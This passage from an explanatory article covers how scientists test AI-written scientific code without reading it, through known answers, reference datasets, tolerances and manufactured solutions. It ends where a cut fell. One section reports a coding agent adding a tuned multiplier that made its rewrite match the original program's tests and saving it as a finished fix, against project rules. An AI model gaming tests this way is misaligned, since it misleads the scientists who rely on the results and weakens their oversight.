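# Testing AI-written scientific code without reading it: known answers, manufactured solutions, planted parameters and invariants

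## What does it mean to check code without reading it?

Researchers use scientific software to simulate systems, analyse data and fit models. They can check a program without reading it by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the output with something they already know about the right output. Software engineers call this black-box testing. The practice is decades older than AI-written code, but it has a new use now that scientists work with coding agents. These are AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, that write, run and revise programs on a person's instructions. A scientist using one can have a working program of several thousand lines without having looked at any of them.

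### Why reading falls short

Traditionally, a second person checks code by reading it, but coding agents can write more than people can easily read. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) describes agents that produce thousands of lines of working code in minutes, which the scientist may then need days or weeks to check. Barnes suggests that verification "may now be replacing code development as the bottleneck" of a project. This is one astronomer's judgement, made without measurements, and he calls the paper's ideas proposals at best and assertions at worst. Agents wrote all of vaibify, his tool for supervising other agents during research, including its interface in JavaScript. Barnes does not know JavaScript, so more time for reading would not have helped him much with that part.

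Human review of AI-written code has been measured in commercial software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026, while the share of code changes that the company attributed to AI rose from near zero to about 90%. The number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though He and colleagues caution that such figures miss defects. Laboratories may well be worse placed, since this company at least had engineers who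 were used to reviewing code. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018), a survey of 62 studies, lists as one obstacle to testing that scientists who write software have little or no training in software engineering.

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have time to read the code. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that an agent can produce hundreds of lines of plausible, consistent code with a subtle error, and that the human reviewer then approves it because it looks correct. This is a position paper without new data. It proposes that other agents review the code instead, though Monperrus concedes that they may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote it.

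Unreadable programs are not new. In the 1980s the engineer Patrick Roache and his colleague Steinberg used computer algebra to generate about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran. In *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, Roache (2019) judges that nobody could have checked this program by reading it, but reports that a test on a problem with a known solution verified it convincingly. A coding agent adds a difficulty that computer algebra did not have, because it works from instructions in ordinary language and its program may do something other than what the scientist intended.

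Testing a program's behaviour is attractive because the effort depends mostly on the problem and much less on the program's length. The tester can also work without knowing the programming language. However, the tester needs some independent knowledge of the right output, which can be hard to get.

### What a test compares

Every test relies on a specification, which is a statement of what the program should compute. For a simulation, this is usually an equation with its starting and boundary conditions. For a data analysis, it may be a procedure, such as "remove readings above this threshold, then average by month". A reference answer is an output that the tester knows is right from a source other than the program under test, such as a formula worked out on paper or a published table.

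Software researchers use the wider term "test oracle" for any procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, treat the shortage of such procedures as a bottleneck for automatic testing. The problem is acute for scientific programs. As Kanewala and Bieman note, people often write them to find answers that nobody has yet. Some models are also too uncertain to give a single correct answer. Even when a reference answer exists, rounding makes it hard to decide how close an output must be to count as a match.

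Code verification checks that a program correctly carries out the mathematics or procedure in its specification. Validation checks that this mathematics or procedure fits the real world, which requires observations. A popular shorthand, which *Astrophysical Validation* (2018) traces to Boehm and Blottner, is "solving the equations right" for verification and "solving the right equations" for validation. Roache treats code verification as a purely mathematical exercise, in which the test problem can be physically absurd as long as it has an exact solution.

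*Verification and Validation Benchmarks* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2007) separates both of these from solution verification, which estimates the numerical error in one run. A correct program still gives a poor answer if the user runs it on too coarse a grid.

### Three errors in one small program

Take a copper bar one metre long whose ends stay at room temperature. At the start, its temperature above the room's follows half a sine wave, from zero at each end to 100 degrees in the middle. A scientist wants to know the temperature at the midpoint ten minutes later, and gives an agent this specification, the heat equation:

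∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

Here T is the temperature above the room's, t is time, x is the distance along the bar, and α is the diffusivity, a measure of how fast heat spreads through a material (about 0.00011 square metres per second for copper). In words, a point cools quickly if it is much hotter than the average of its neighbours. The simplest program cuts the bar into pieces of length Δx, moves forward in time steps of length Δt, and at each step replaces the temperature Tᵢ at point i by

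Tᵢ + α Δt (Tᵢ₊₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁) / Δx²

This is the explicit Euler scheme, which Roy's *Verification* uses as a textbook example. With pieces of 10 centimetres and steps of 10 seconds, sixty repetitions give 52.2 degrees at the midpoint. The equation also has an exact solution for this starting shape. The midpoint temperature is 100 × exp(−απ²t/L²), where L is the length of the bar, and the formula gives 52.1 degrees after ten minutes. The difference of a tenth of a degree comes from the coarse grid.

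Suppose first that the agent has left out an exponent, so the program divides by Δx instead of Δx² and gives 93.7 degrees. The output looks plausible because the simulated bar still cools smoothly and symmetrically, and a reader could easily overlook one missing exponent among thousands of lines. Comparing the result with 52.1 exposes the error at once.

A wrong equation is harder to catch. Say the bar is now half copper and half steel, with the copper end at 100 degrees and the steel end at zero, and the scientist wants to know the final temperature of the joint. Someone adapts the specification only by giving α a different value in each half. This is a mistake in the derivation, because heat must leave the copper as fast as it enters the steel, and the adapted equation does not enforce that. If copper conducts eight times as well as steel, the joint should settle at 88.9 degrees, but the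 adapted equation gives 50 for any pair of metals. A program can solve that equation correctly and pass every test derived from it. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) makes the same distinction between correct programming and correct equations.

If the scientist had supplied the right equation and the agent had substituted the simpler one without saying so, the same output of 50 degrees would be a coding error, and a test based on the scientist's equation would catch it. If the agent also writes the specification, the scientist loses that protection unless somebody checks the derivation.

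Finally, the physics can be wrong. The original equation assumes that heat leaves the copper bar only through its ends, but a real bar without insulation loses heat along its whole surface. If the bar is a centimetre thick and still air removes 10 watts per square metre for each degree the bar is warmer than the air, a plausible figure, then a thermometer at the midpoint would read about 26 degrees after ten minutes, half of what the program gives. The code and the derivation are both correct given the equation's assumption, so mathematics alone cannot reveal the error, and the scientist has to measure a real bar.

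Oberkampf and Trucano advise checking the mathematics before comparing results with measurements, even though agreement with reality is the final goal, because errors can cancel. Suppose a stray factor of two in the code doubles the bar's diffusivity. The program then gives 27 degrees at the midpoint, within about a degree of the real, uninsulated bar, and a scientist who began with the measurement would take both the program and the theory to be sound. On a bar two metres long with a starting temperature profile of the same shape, the program would give 72 degrees while the real bar had cooled to 42.

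Scientists seem prone to this mistake. According to Kanewala and Bieman, they tend to treat the code and the model as one thing, so they test the code to assess the model rather than to find programming faults. Their survey cites reports of scientists who thought they had to change the physics or devise new algorithms, and later traced the problem to small faults in the code. It also cites papers that scientists had to retract because of software faults.

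Verification and validation are easier to separate for a copper bar than for a large simulation. *Grounds for trust* (2019) reports that the philosophers Eric Winsberg and Margaret Morrison think the two cannot always be clearly divided. Oberkampf and Trucano defend the distinction, but they acknowledge a related problem with complex equations, where it is practically impossible to distinguish errors in the mathematics, the algorithm and the programming by looking only at the output. A failed test therefore shows that something is wrong, but not where.

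### What the tester has to know beforehand

The methods differ in how much of the right answer they require. The known-answer test requires the most. It runs the program on an input with a reference answer and compares the output with that answer, as with the 52.1 degrees above. It also has the narrowest reach, because exact or highly accurate answers exist for only a few isolated cases, as Oberkampf and Trucano stress.

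A tester who knows the equation but none of its useful solutions can use the method of manufactured solutions. The tester chooses a function, works out what term must be added to the equation to make that function an exact solution, and checks whether the program returns the function when it solves the modified equation.

Many scientific programs estimate unknown quantities from data instead of solving an equation of this kind. To test them, it is enough to know the process that generates the data. In parameter recovery, the tester picks values for the unknown quantities, simulates data from them, and checks that the fitting program returns those values. Bayesian programs return a spread of plausible values rather than a single estimate. Simulation-based calibration tests them by repeating the exercise over many simulated datasets and checking whether the ranks of the true values within those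 spreads are evenly distributed.

Sometimes the tester knows only a property that every right answer must have. The tester can then check an invariant, such as a total mass that must stay constant, or a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how a stated change in the input must affect the output. On the copper bar, doubling every starting temperature must double every later one. Barr and colleagues call such checks partial oracles because the tester can use them to judge only some outputs.

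Working scientists already do some of this informally, and *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) recommends that AI programming tools supply such comparisons along with mathematical code. Passing any of these tests shows only that the program agrees with the test, but research needs it to agree with the scientific claim. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) identifies this gap in AI systems that carry out research.

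The size of the gap depends on what the scientist must supply and which errors get through. For the comparison with 52.1 degrees, the scientist must supply an exact solution, which takes some calculus or a good textbook. This test catches the missing exponent, but it involves only copper, so it misses faults in the part of the program that handles the joint with steel. The doubling test requires only knowing that the heat equation is linear. However, the program with the missing exponent passes it, because its wrong temperatures also double.

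## How is code tested against an answer that is already known?

How much a known-answer test proves depends first on where the reference answer came from. The strongest source is an exact formula, followed by certified values from a standards body, then published results for a standard problem, and finally the output of an older program.

### Where reference answers come from

The 52.1 degrees for the copper bar came from an exact formula, T = 100 sin(πx/L) exp(−απ²t/L²), which anyone can check by hand. Its rate of change in time and α times its second derivative along the bar both equal −απ²/L² times T, so it satisfies the heat equation. The remaining risks are miscopying the formula or using it for a bar with different conditions at its ends.

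In statistics the formula is usually known, but the arithmetic can be inaccurate because a computer stores each number to a limited number of digits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore publishes the Statistical Reference Datasets, a collection of test data with certified results. According to NIST's *STRD Background Information*, industry had raised concerns about the numerical accuracy of statistical software. A scientist can run any program on the data and compare its results with the certified values. Liu, Guthrie and colleagues point out in *MCMC in StRD* that rounding errors are often harmless but can change the conclusions of an analysis, and that the software is increasingly written by people who are not statisticians and may not know of the problem. Coding agents have presumably increased the number of such people.

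Users have to trust NIST's calculation rather than repeat it, but few would mind. The bigger problem is that the datasets cover few methods. Liu and colleagues list four areas that the datasets originally addressed, including univariate statistics and regression. The trade magazine Spectroscopy (2025) still found certified results for only a few of the simplest statistical algorithms.

Some standard problems have no exact solution, such as the flow in a square box whose lid slides sideways. For these, researchers publish tables of results computed by their own programs, and others try to match them. If several groups got the same numbers by different methods, they are unlikely to share an error, but a table from a single program will contain any errors that program made. Cryptography has the same problem. *Finding Bugs and Features Using Cryptographically-Informed Functional Testing* (Fenzi,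 Gilcher and Virdia) notes that developers often use the first program for a new algorithm to generate the known answers for later ones, so its bugs can spread.

Agreement with an older program is the weakest evidence, because the older program may never have been shown to be correct. Two programs can agree because they share an error, such as a misprint from the same textbook or a fault in a library that both use. If they disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. A coding agent told to make the outputs match may well reproduce the old program's faults.

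Agreement between two programs is stronger evidence if they work differently. In *Dark matter-baryons elastic coupling* (2026), cosmologists put the same model of dark matter into several programs, including CLASS and SymBoltz. CLASS uses an approximation for the period when light and ordinary matter were tightly coupled, while SymBoltz solves the full equations throughout. The results were compatible, apart from differences of up to 2% on small scales for very large values of the new coupling, so the approximation cannot have caused much error. However, the same team added the new physics to both programs, so a mistake in deriving it would have affected both.

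Comparing programs with each other gives only weak evidence that they are correct, but scientists still do it because an older program, unlike an exact formula, returns an output for every input it accepts.

### Setting a tolerance

The tester has to decide how much difference from the reference answer to accept. One common measure is the log relative error, or LRE, which Stata, a maker of statistical software, describes in reporting how its own package does on NIST's datasets:

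LRE = −log₁₀(|computed − certified| / |certified|)

The LRE is roughly the number of correct digits, so an error of one part in a thousand gives an LRE of 3. In the copper bar example, the exact temperature is 52.13 degrees. The correct program gives 52.23 degrees, for an LRE of 2.7, while the program with the missing exponent gives 93.7 degrees, for an LRE of 0.1.

Whether a score is good depends on the calculation. Most scientific programs use double-precision numbers, which carry about 16 digits, so an LRE of 3 for the mean of a few hundred ordinary measurements would suggest a fault, but it is respectable for a simulation on a coarse grid. The formula can't be used when the certified value is zero, so the tester has to use the plain difference or divide it by some other typical size.

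Suppose the agent's program for the copper bar stops one step early, after 59 repetitions instead of 60, which is an easy mistake to make. It then gives 52.8 degrees, which is 1.3% too high. A tolerance of 2% would let this error through, while a tolerance of 0.1% would fail even the correct program, because the coarse grid alone puts its answer off by almost 0.2%. A tolerance of 0.5% or 1% would separate the two programs, but to choose it sensibly the tester needs to estimate the grid error by running the program on finer grids. Without that estimate, the tester may be tempted to loosen the tolerance until the test passes, and a pass is then weak evidence that the program is correct.

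### Why one right answer is not enough

A program can match a reference answer to every digit and still fail badly on another input. Suppose an agent writes a program for the variance of a sample, using a formula from many textbooks:

(Σx² − (Σx)²/n) / (n − 1)

The formula is convenient because the program goes through the data only once, adding up the values and their squares. For the four numbers 4, 7, 13 and 16, the squares add up to 490 and the numbers to 40, so the variance is (490 − 40²/4)/3 = 30, which is correct.

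Adding 10⁹ to each number does not change the spread, so the variance should still be 30. In double precision the program returns about −170.7, although a variance cannot be negative. The two quantities in the subtraction are now both close to 4 × 10¹⁸ and should differ by 90. Neighbouring double-precision numbers of that size are 512 apart, so the computed difference can be 0 or ±512, but not 90. Here it is −512, and dividing by 3 gives −170.7.

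NIST's *Univariate Summary Statistics* calls this cancellation error and associates it with data that vary little relative to their size. Many computers record times as the number of seconds since 1970, which is now about 1.8 billion, so the times of a few events on one afternoon vary little relative to their size, much like the numbers in the example.

The error is also easy to miss when it is small. With 10⁷ added to each number, the program still returns exactly 30, and with 10⁸ it returns 29.3, which a scientist could easily accept. A program that first finds the mean and then sums the squared differences from it returns 30 in all of these cases. Both programs return 30 for the original numbers 4, 7, 13 and 16, so a test on those alone cannot distinguish them.

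An exact solution can also be too simple to exercise the part of the program that contains the fault. Roache makes this point about two textbook solutions for fluid flow. In Poiseuille flow, pressure pushes a fluid between two fixed plates, and in Couette flow one plate slides and drags the fluid along. The equations of fluid motion contain advection terms, which describe how a moving fluid carries its own momentum with it. If u is the speed along the plates and v the speed across them, the advection terms for u are

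u ∂u/∂x + v ∂u/∂y

where x runs along the plates and y across them. In both flows u stays the same all the way along the plates, so ∂u/∂x is zero, and nothing moves across, so v is zero. Both products vanish. An agent could give the advection terms the wrong sign, or leave them out, and the program would still return exactly the right flow. More such tests would not help much, since these flows have simple exact solutions largely because the hard terms drop out.

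### Known-answer tests in cryptography

Cryptographers have used this kind of test for decades and call it a "known-answer test". Mouha and Celi, in *Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, trace official tests of this sort to 1977, when the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, published fixed inputs and outputs for checking encryption devices. The Bureau added tests on random-looking data to catch devices built "just to pass the [fixed] test set". A single wrong bit counts as a failure, so the gaps that cryptographers found in these tests come from the choice of inputs and answers, not from loose tolerances.

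The best-documented gaps concern hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. From 2007 to 2012, NIST ran a competition for a new standard hash function, SHA-3. Every entry had to include a reference program and a set of known answers. Because the functions were new, the answers had to come from the designers' own programs, so they could show only whether two versions of a program agreed, not whether either was right.

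Mouha, Raunak and colleagues (2018) later retested all 86 available reference programs and found bugs in 41 of them. They used no known answers, only properties that every hash function should have. A change anywhere in the message should change the fingerprint, a change to data beyond the end of the message should not, and a message that arrives in pieces should get the same fingerprint as the whole. Fenzi and colleagues counted 19 programs that failed the check on changes within the message, 17 that failed on data beyond its end, and 32 that failed on messages in pieces. These add up to more than 41 because some programs failed more than one check.

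One of the bugs went unnoticed for seven years in every submitted version of BLAKE, a finalist in the competition. It appeared only when an incomplete block of data arrived before a complete one, so the program gave the right fingerprint for a message received all at once. An attacker could have used the bug to alter a message without altering its fingerprint.

Mouha and Celi examined CoreCrypto, Apple's cryptographic library for iPhones, iPads and Macs, which had passed NIST's official validation. For 11 of its 12 hash functions, a message of about 4 gigabytes or more sent the program into an endless loop. The cause was one constant that would have been correct on a 32-bit machine. The official tests stopped at 65,535 bits, or about 8 kilobytes, roughly half a million times shorter than the messages that triggered the bug. In its documentation, NIST had described tests on messages of about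 that 8-kilobyte length as adequate for detecting errors.

NIST responded by adding a test with very large messages. In 2022 another serious fault came to light in the designers' own code for Keccak, the function that had won the competition. Mouha and colleagues had found nothing wrong with that code in 2018, and the new test could not have caught the fault either, because it occurred only when a small piece of data was followed by a very large one.

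### AI agents and the programs they rewrite

Scientists have begun to have coding agents rewrite established programs, often in a newer programming language, and to use the original program's output as the expected answers. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes such a project at Anthropic. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had to rewrite CLASS, the cosmology program mentioned above, which predicts the statistical pattern of the light left over from the Big Bang. The new version was also meant to calculate how its output changes with each input parameter, which speeds up fitting the model to data. Mishra-Sharma is not a specialist in this kind of program and steered the agent only lightly, so the project relied heavily on the comparison with CLASS.

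The target was agreement with CLASS within 0.1%, because CLASS typically agrees that closely with CAMB, the other standard program for the job. This is sensible, since below that level it would be unclear which of the two programs the new one should match. After a few days, the agent's program agreed with CLASS to better than 1% across its various outputs, a looser standard than the target. Mishra-Sharma says the program is not production-grade because it does not match CLASS closely enough in some regimes. For a while, the agent also ran its tests at only one set of cosmological parameters, so the tests could not detect faults that appear only at other values. All of this comes from Anthropic's account of its own model.

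*Physics Is All You Need* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a related project in more detail. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code over 12 working days while it rewrote the main calculation of CLASS-PT, an extension of CLASS that predicts how galaxies cluster. The new code was about 2,100 lines long. Nguyen logged 15 problems, and the agent solved 10 of them on its own by checking its numbers against the original's. These were ordinary mistakes, such as wrong units, a matrix stored in the wrong order and incomplete formulas.

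The comparison was less helpful when the whole approach was wrong. CLASS-PT can do part of the calculation in two ways, and the agent had copied the simpler one, which treats blurring of the galaxy pattern as equal in all directions. The tests showed errors of between 8% and 86% for 33 of the project's 57 sessions, while the agent kept adjusting coefficients that could not fix them. Nguyen asked it to reconsider the design, but that didn't work, so he finally told it that the blurring depends on direction. The agent then rewrote the calculation in one session, and the errors fell to 1–2%.

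One faulty fix passed every test. After the rewrite, two of the nine output curves were still off by 1–2%. The agent added a multiplier to one of the formulas, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine curves within 1% of the original. It saved the change as a finished fix, but 0.27 corresponds to nothing in the theory or in CLASS-PT. The agent had tuned it to one set of cosmological parameters at one point in cosmic history, and according to Nguyen the program would have given wrong predictions for any other. The project's written rules forbade fudge factors, but the agent had treated the multiplier as a free parameter of an existing formula.

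Nguyen removed the patch within an hour, after asking the agent what the number stood for and seeing what happened when it was set to zero. The proper correction was three lines of code with no tuned numbers.

A stricter tolerance would not have solved the problem. The finished program's largest error is 0.31% for the simplest curves and 0.89% for the kind that the agent had patched, so a limit of 0.5% would have rejected the right formula too. Comparing the programs at many parameter values should expose a number tuned to one case, but Nguyen had required such tests from the start and reports that something else caught the patch. This is a single project with a single supervisor, so it cannot show how often agents make such patches.

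Neither project could have exposed a mistake in the original program, because an agent that copied the mistake would have scored perfectly. The risk is modest for CLASS because a second program, CAMB, gives nearly the same results. A laboratory's own twenty-year-old Fortran program usually has no second program to check it against.

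## How does the method of manufactured solutions test an equation solver?

In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester chooses an answer first and then changes the problem so that this answer is correct. This lets a laboratory with one old program and nothing to compare it with test the program against an exact answer, as long as somebody can write down the equation it solves, even if nobody can solve that equation.

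The method tests programs that solve differential equations approximately on a grid, such as the one for the copper bar. Roache notes that these equations cover most of classical physics and some models in economics and ecology.

### From a chosen function to a source term

Consider a bar that receives steady heat along its length while its ends stay at room temperature. In suitable units, its final temperature obeys

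−u″ = f

where u is the temperature above the room's, u″ is its second derivative along the bar, and f is the heat supplied at each point, known as the source term. A scientist normally knows f and wants u. The tester goes the other way and picks a function for u, say sin(πx) on a bar that runs from x = 0 to x = 1. This is the manufactured solution. Its second derivative is −π² sin(πx), so the matching source term is f = π² sin(πx). Given this f and a temperature of zero at each end, the program should return sin(πx).

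The method is not circular, although according to Roache it sounds that way to many people at first. The program receives only the source term and the conditions at the ends, not sin(πx), and has to work out the temperatures from those. The tester only has to differentiate, which is mechanical for any ordinary formula. The program has to do the reverse, which nobody can do on paper for most equations of practical interest.

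The heated bar is simple enough to solve by hand anyway, so the method gains little there. Roache's own example is the Burgers equation, which researchers use as a simple stand-in for the equations of fluid flow:

∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x + α ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is a speed and α acts like a viscosity. The product u ∂u/∂x is an advection term, of the kind that vanished in the Poiseuille and Couette flows. For the manufactured solution, Roache takes a travelling wave:

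U = A + sin(x − Ct)

This function does not satisfy the Burgers equation. To find out by how much it fails, the tester moves every term to the left-hand side and puts U in. The derivative of U in time is −C cos(x − Ct), its first derivative in space is cos(x − Ct), and its second is −sin(x − Ct). What remains is the source term:

Q = −C cos(x − Ct) + [A + sin(x − Ct)] cos(x − Ct) + α sin(x − Ct)

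Adding Q to the right-hand side of the original equation makes U an exact solution. The tester starts the program from U at time zero, supplies the values of U at the ends, and compares the output with U at later times. If an agent has given the advection term the wrong sign, the program's output will differ from U no matter how fine the grid is.

Roache also uses sin(t) eˣ, which looks nothing like a flow, and considers it equally good. The same function can test several programs. When he adds a crude turbulence term to the Burgers equation, U stays the same and only Q changes. The tester can also keep U and change whether the condition at the ends fixes the value, the slope, or a mixture of the two. This is useful because programs often handle each type of condition with separate code.

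For a realistic system of several equations, the source terms can fill pages. Computer algebra software can derive them and write them as code, which the tester can insert without reading. William Rider, whom Roache describes as an experienced reviewer, objected that source terms are still difficult, prone to error and need extensive debugging. Roache accepts that the method is a burden, but argues that learning the software is worth the effort over many programs.

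The source term sometimes contains mistakes. In one project Roache describes, the algebra software wrote its constants to single precision, about seven digits, inside a double-precision program, which spoiled the first round of tests. Such a mistake usually delays the testing rather than letting a faulty program pass, because the output doesn't match the chosen function and the tester looks for the reason. But a faulty program can pass if an agent derived the source term from the same wrong equation it used in the program.

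### Refining the grid

Even a correct program will not return sin(πx) exactly, because the grid introduces an error of its own. A known-answer test deals with this by setting a tolerance, which is hard to choose well. Testers who use manufactured solutions normally measure how fast the error shrinks as the grid gets finer. For a well-behaved problem,

E ≈ C hᵖ

where E is the error, h is the spacing of the grid points, C is a constant, and p is the order of accuracy. Halving the spacing divides the error by 2ᵖ, so two runs are enough to measure p:

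p = log₂(E(h) / E(h/2))

This is the observed order of accuracy. The theoretical order comes from analysing the numerical method on paper, so the tester needs to know which method the program is supposed to use but does not need to see the code. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, ranks the ways of judging a program from least to most rigorous: an expert's opinion of the output, the size of the error, whether the error shrinks at all, and whether it shrinks at the theoretical rate. He recommends the last test because it is the hardest to pass and therefore the most sensitive to mistakes.

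The usual program for the heated bar replaces u″ at point i with the central difference (uᵢ₊₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₋₁)/h², which has a theoretical order of 2. The table gives the largest error for a correct program and for one whose diffusion coefficient is 1% too large, so it solves −1.01 u″ = f.

| Spacing h | Error of the correct program | Error with the coefficient 1% too large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00827 | 0.00172 |
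| 0.05 | 0.00206 | 0.00786 |
| 0.025 | 0.00051 | 0.00939 |

The correct program's error falls by a factor of four at each step, so its observed order is 2. On the coarsest grid, however, the faulty program looks almost five times as accurate. The coarse grid makes the temperature 0.8% too high and the wrong coefficient makes it 1% too low, so the two errors nearly cancel. A tester who used only that grid and a tolerance of 0.5% would accept the faulty program and reject the correct one. On finer grids the grid error shrinks but the effect of the coefficient remains, so the faulty program's error rises towards 0.0099.

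Refinement exposes this fault only because the tester knows the right answer. Scientists often check a program by comparing its outputs on successive grids, which is called a self-convergence test. The faulty program passes this test even though it converges to the wrong temperature. At the middle of the bar, it returns 0.99828, 0.99214 and 0.99061 on the three grids. The gaps between these values are about 0.0061 and 0.0015, so they shrink by about a factor of four, as they should for a second-order method.

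When a problem involves time, the tester has to refine the time steps as well. Roy works through the copper bar program's scheme and finds that it is second order in space but only first order in time. With pieces of 10 centimetres and steps of 10 seconds, the program's midpoint temperature was 0.096 degrees too high. If the tester halves the length of the pieces but keeps the same time steps, the temperature comes out 0.115 degrees too low, so a correct program appears to have got worse. If the tester also cuts the time steps to a quarter of their length, the error is 0.024 degrees, a quarter of the original error, as expected.

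A correct program can also fail the test because it stops calculating too soon. Many solvers reach their answer by repeated approximation and stop once the changes become small. If they stop too early, the error that remains is much larger than the small grid error on the finer grids. Roy advises keeping both this error and the rounding error at least 100 times smaller than the grid error, which means below about 0.000005 on the finest grid in the table. Roache warns that the default stopping rules in commercial fluid-flow programs are often far too loose, and recommends changing the rule to check whether the observed order changes too.

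The theoretical order may be wrong. Roache describes a radiation transport program that the tester expected to be third order throughout, based on a one-dimensional analysis. In several dimensions, some measures of its error were only second order. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the code has a bug. Roache would still call such a program usable, and verified at the order it achieves.

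### Choosing a function that tests the whole program

The function sin(πx) is convenient but not a very good choice, because it is zero at both ends of the bar. A program that ignores the end temperatures it is given and always uses zero would pass. An easy fix here is to add a straight line and use 1 + x + sin(πx). The source term stays the same, because a straight line's second derivative is zero, but the end temperatures become 1 and 2. The correct program has the same errors as before, while the program that always uses zero is off by 2 at the right-hand end.

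The same function can hide a subtler fault. Suppose the scientist wants to specify the temperature's slope at the right-hand end instead of its value, and the agent estimates that slope by taking the difference between the last two grid points and dividing by h. This formula is only first order, and it should make the whole solution first order too. But with sin(πx), the largest errors on the three grids are 0.0259, 0.0065 and 0.0016, so the program passes as second order. This happens because the formula's main error is proportional to the second derivative at the end of the bar, which is zero for sin(πx). With eˣ as the manufactured solution, the errors are 0.132, 0.067 and 0.034, and the fault is visible because they only halve each time.

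Roache mentions first-order formulas at a single boundary point when he discusses the method's sensitivity. Newcomers tend to doubt that the method can detect subtle errors. People who still dislike it after seeing many examples usually object that it is too sensitive, because it detects faults like these formulas, which may hardly change the size of the error.

Roy recommends smooth functions built from sines, cosines and exponentials, none of whose derivatives vanish. The program must also be able to handle the function's values, so a program that takes the square root of a temperature needs a function that is always positive. No term in the equation should be much larger than the others, or a mistake in a small term may go unnoticed, though Roache considers a tenfold difference harmless. In two dimensions, a function of x plus a function of y is a poor choice, however complicated the two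 are, because the mixed derivative ∂²u/∂x∂y is always zero and the test cannot show whether the program handles that term correctly.

A realistic solution can make a worse test than an artificial one, because some terms are tiny in real flows. But realism has helped persuade sceptics. Roache describes researchers who built a realistic manufactured solution for a glacier flow model when glaciologists still distrusted such models. The Parallel Ice Sheet Model, which climate researchers use widely, now includes tests of this kind, and its developers run them every day. Daily testing would also suit a program that an agent keeps revising, because a pass applies only to the version tested.

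### The first use and a blind test

Roache and Steinberg were the first to use the method systematically, in 1984, to test the computer-generated Fortran they could not check by reading. Roache recalls that acceptance was slow and that even senior researchers misunderstood the method. Many specialists now consider it the best available test for equation solvers.

The most direct evidence on how many mistakes the method finds comes from *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Salari and Knupp, 2000), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Salari had written and verified a program for fluid flow. Knupp then planted mistakes in it, and Salari tested the altered versions without knowing what Knupp had changed. Roache describes the program as a full one with many options, able to simulate both compressible and incompressible flow.

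There were 21 cases, including one in which Knupp had changed nothing. Ten of the planted mistakes would have made the program's answers less accurate, and Salari's tests detected all ten. They also detected several less serious mistakes but missed several others, which Roache describes as formal errors that do not affect the order of convergence. A few cases involved something other than the solution, such as a wrong time step or an error in processing the results.

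Ten out of ten is a strong result, but the sample is small and the conditions were favourable. Salari knew the program thoroughly, including what order of accuracy to expect. A scientist testing an agent's program has to either trust the agent's description of its numerical method or specify the method in advance. The planted mistakes also came from one expert, who may not make the same kinds of mistakes as a coding agent.

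### Mistakes that escape

Checking the order cannot reveal mistakes whose effects shrink at the same rate as the ordinary grid error. Suppose the agent's program for the heated bar uses the average of the source term at the two neighbouring points instead of its value at the point itself. The largest errors are then 0.0411, 0.0103 and 0.0026. The observed order is still 2, but every error is five times as large as it should be. According to *Rigorous Code Verification*, the only way to find such bugs is to derive the expected error on a particular grid from theory and compare it with the actual error. For the heated bar, the largest error should be about π²h²/12, or 0.0082 on the coarsest grid, so the comparison exposes the mistake. A scientist who missed it would still get the right answer on a fine enough grid, but would need more than twice as many points along the bar to reach the same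 accuracy.

The first limit Roache lists is that the method does not detect mistakes that affect only speed. If a fault makes the solver's iterations converge slowly but still reach the right answer, the error on each grid is unchanged. Roache does not count this as a failure of verification, because the answers are accurate.

A more serious gap is that the method doesn't test approximations that don't depend on the grid. To simulate air flowing past a wing, a program has to end its simulated region somewhere, perhaps ten wing lengths away, although the real air continues. Making the grid finer does not move that edge. The manufactured solution does not test whether the edge is far enough away, because the tester supplies the exact values of the chosen function there. To check that, the scientist has to repeat the actual simulation with the edge further out and see whether the result changes.

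Solutions with jumps or kinks need extra care, for example at the joint between copper and steel. Heat flow equals conductivity times slope, so if the manufactured solution is smooth, the heat flow changes eightfold at the joint, and the source term needs an infinitely sharp spike to make up the difference. A function that is flat at the joint avoids the spike, but the test is weak because no heat crosses the joint. The tester has to choose a function with a kink, eight times as steep in the steel as in the copper. This test would catch an agent that had left out the heat balance at the joint.

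Shock waves are harder to test, because numerical methods that are nominally second order often fall to first order at a jump. Researchers have developed versions of the method of manufactured solutions for such problems. Testers can also check the shock-handling code separately, on simpler problems with known solutions, and assume that the rest of the program doesn't interfere with it. Roache notes that this assumption requires some knowledge of how the code is organised. Someone who has not read the program would have to rely on the agent's description of it.

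A pass also covers only the options switched on during the test. If a program has 100 combinations of options that affect one another, each combination needs its own grid refinement study. Roache argues that manufactured solutions still reduce the work, because one well-chosen function can replace perhaps ten simplified textbook problems for each combination. That would cut the number of studies from 1,000 to 100.

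Finally, the program has to accept an arbitrary source term and arbitrary boundary values, and some programs don't. A coding agent can probably add these features quickly. The scientist should then use that same version for the research, with the extra source term set to zero, because the test applies only to the version that was tested.

### Checking the programs that train a language model

AI researchers have used manufactured solutions to check the example programs that a language model learns from. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to write equation solvers. They first assembled 71 solvers for eight families of equations, based on standard methods from the literature, and trained the models to imitate them. A fault in one of these solvers could therefore spread to the programs the models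 write.

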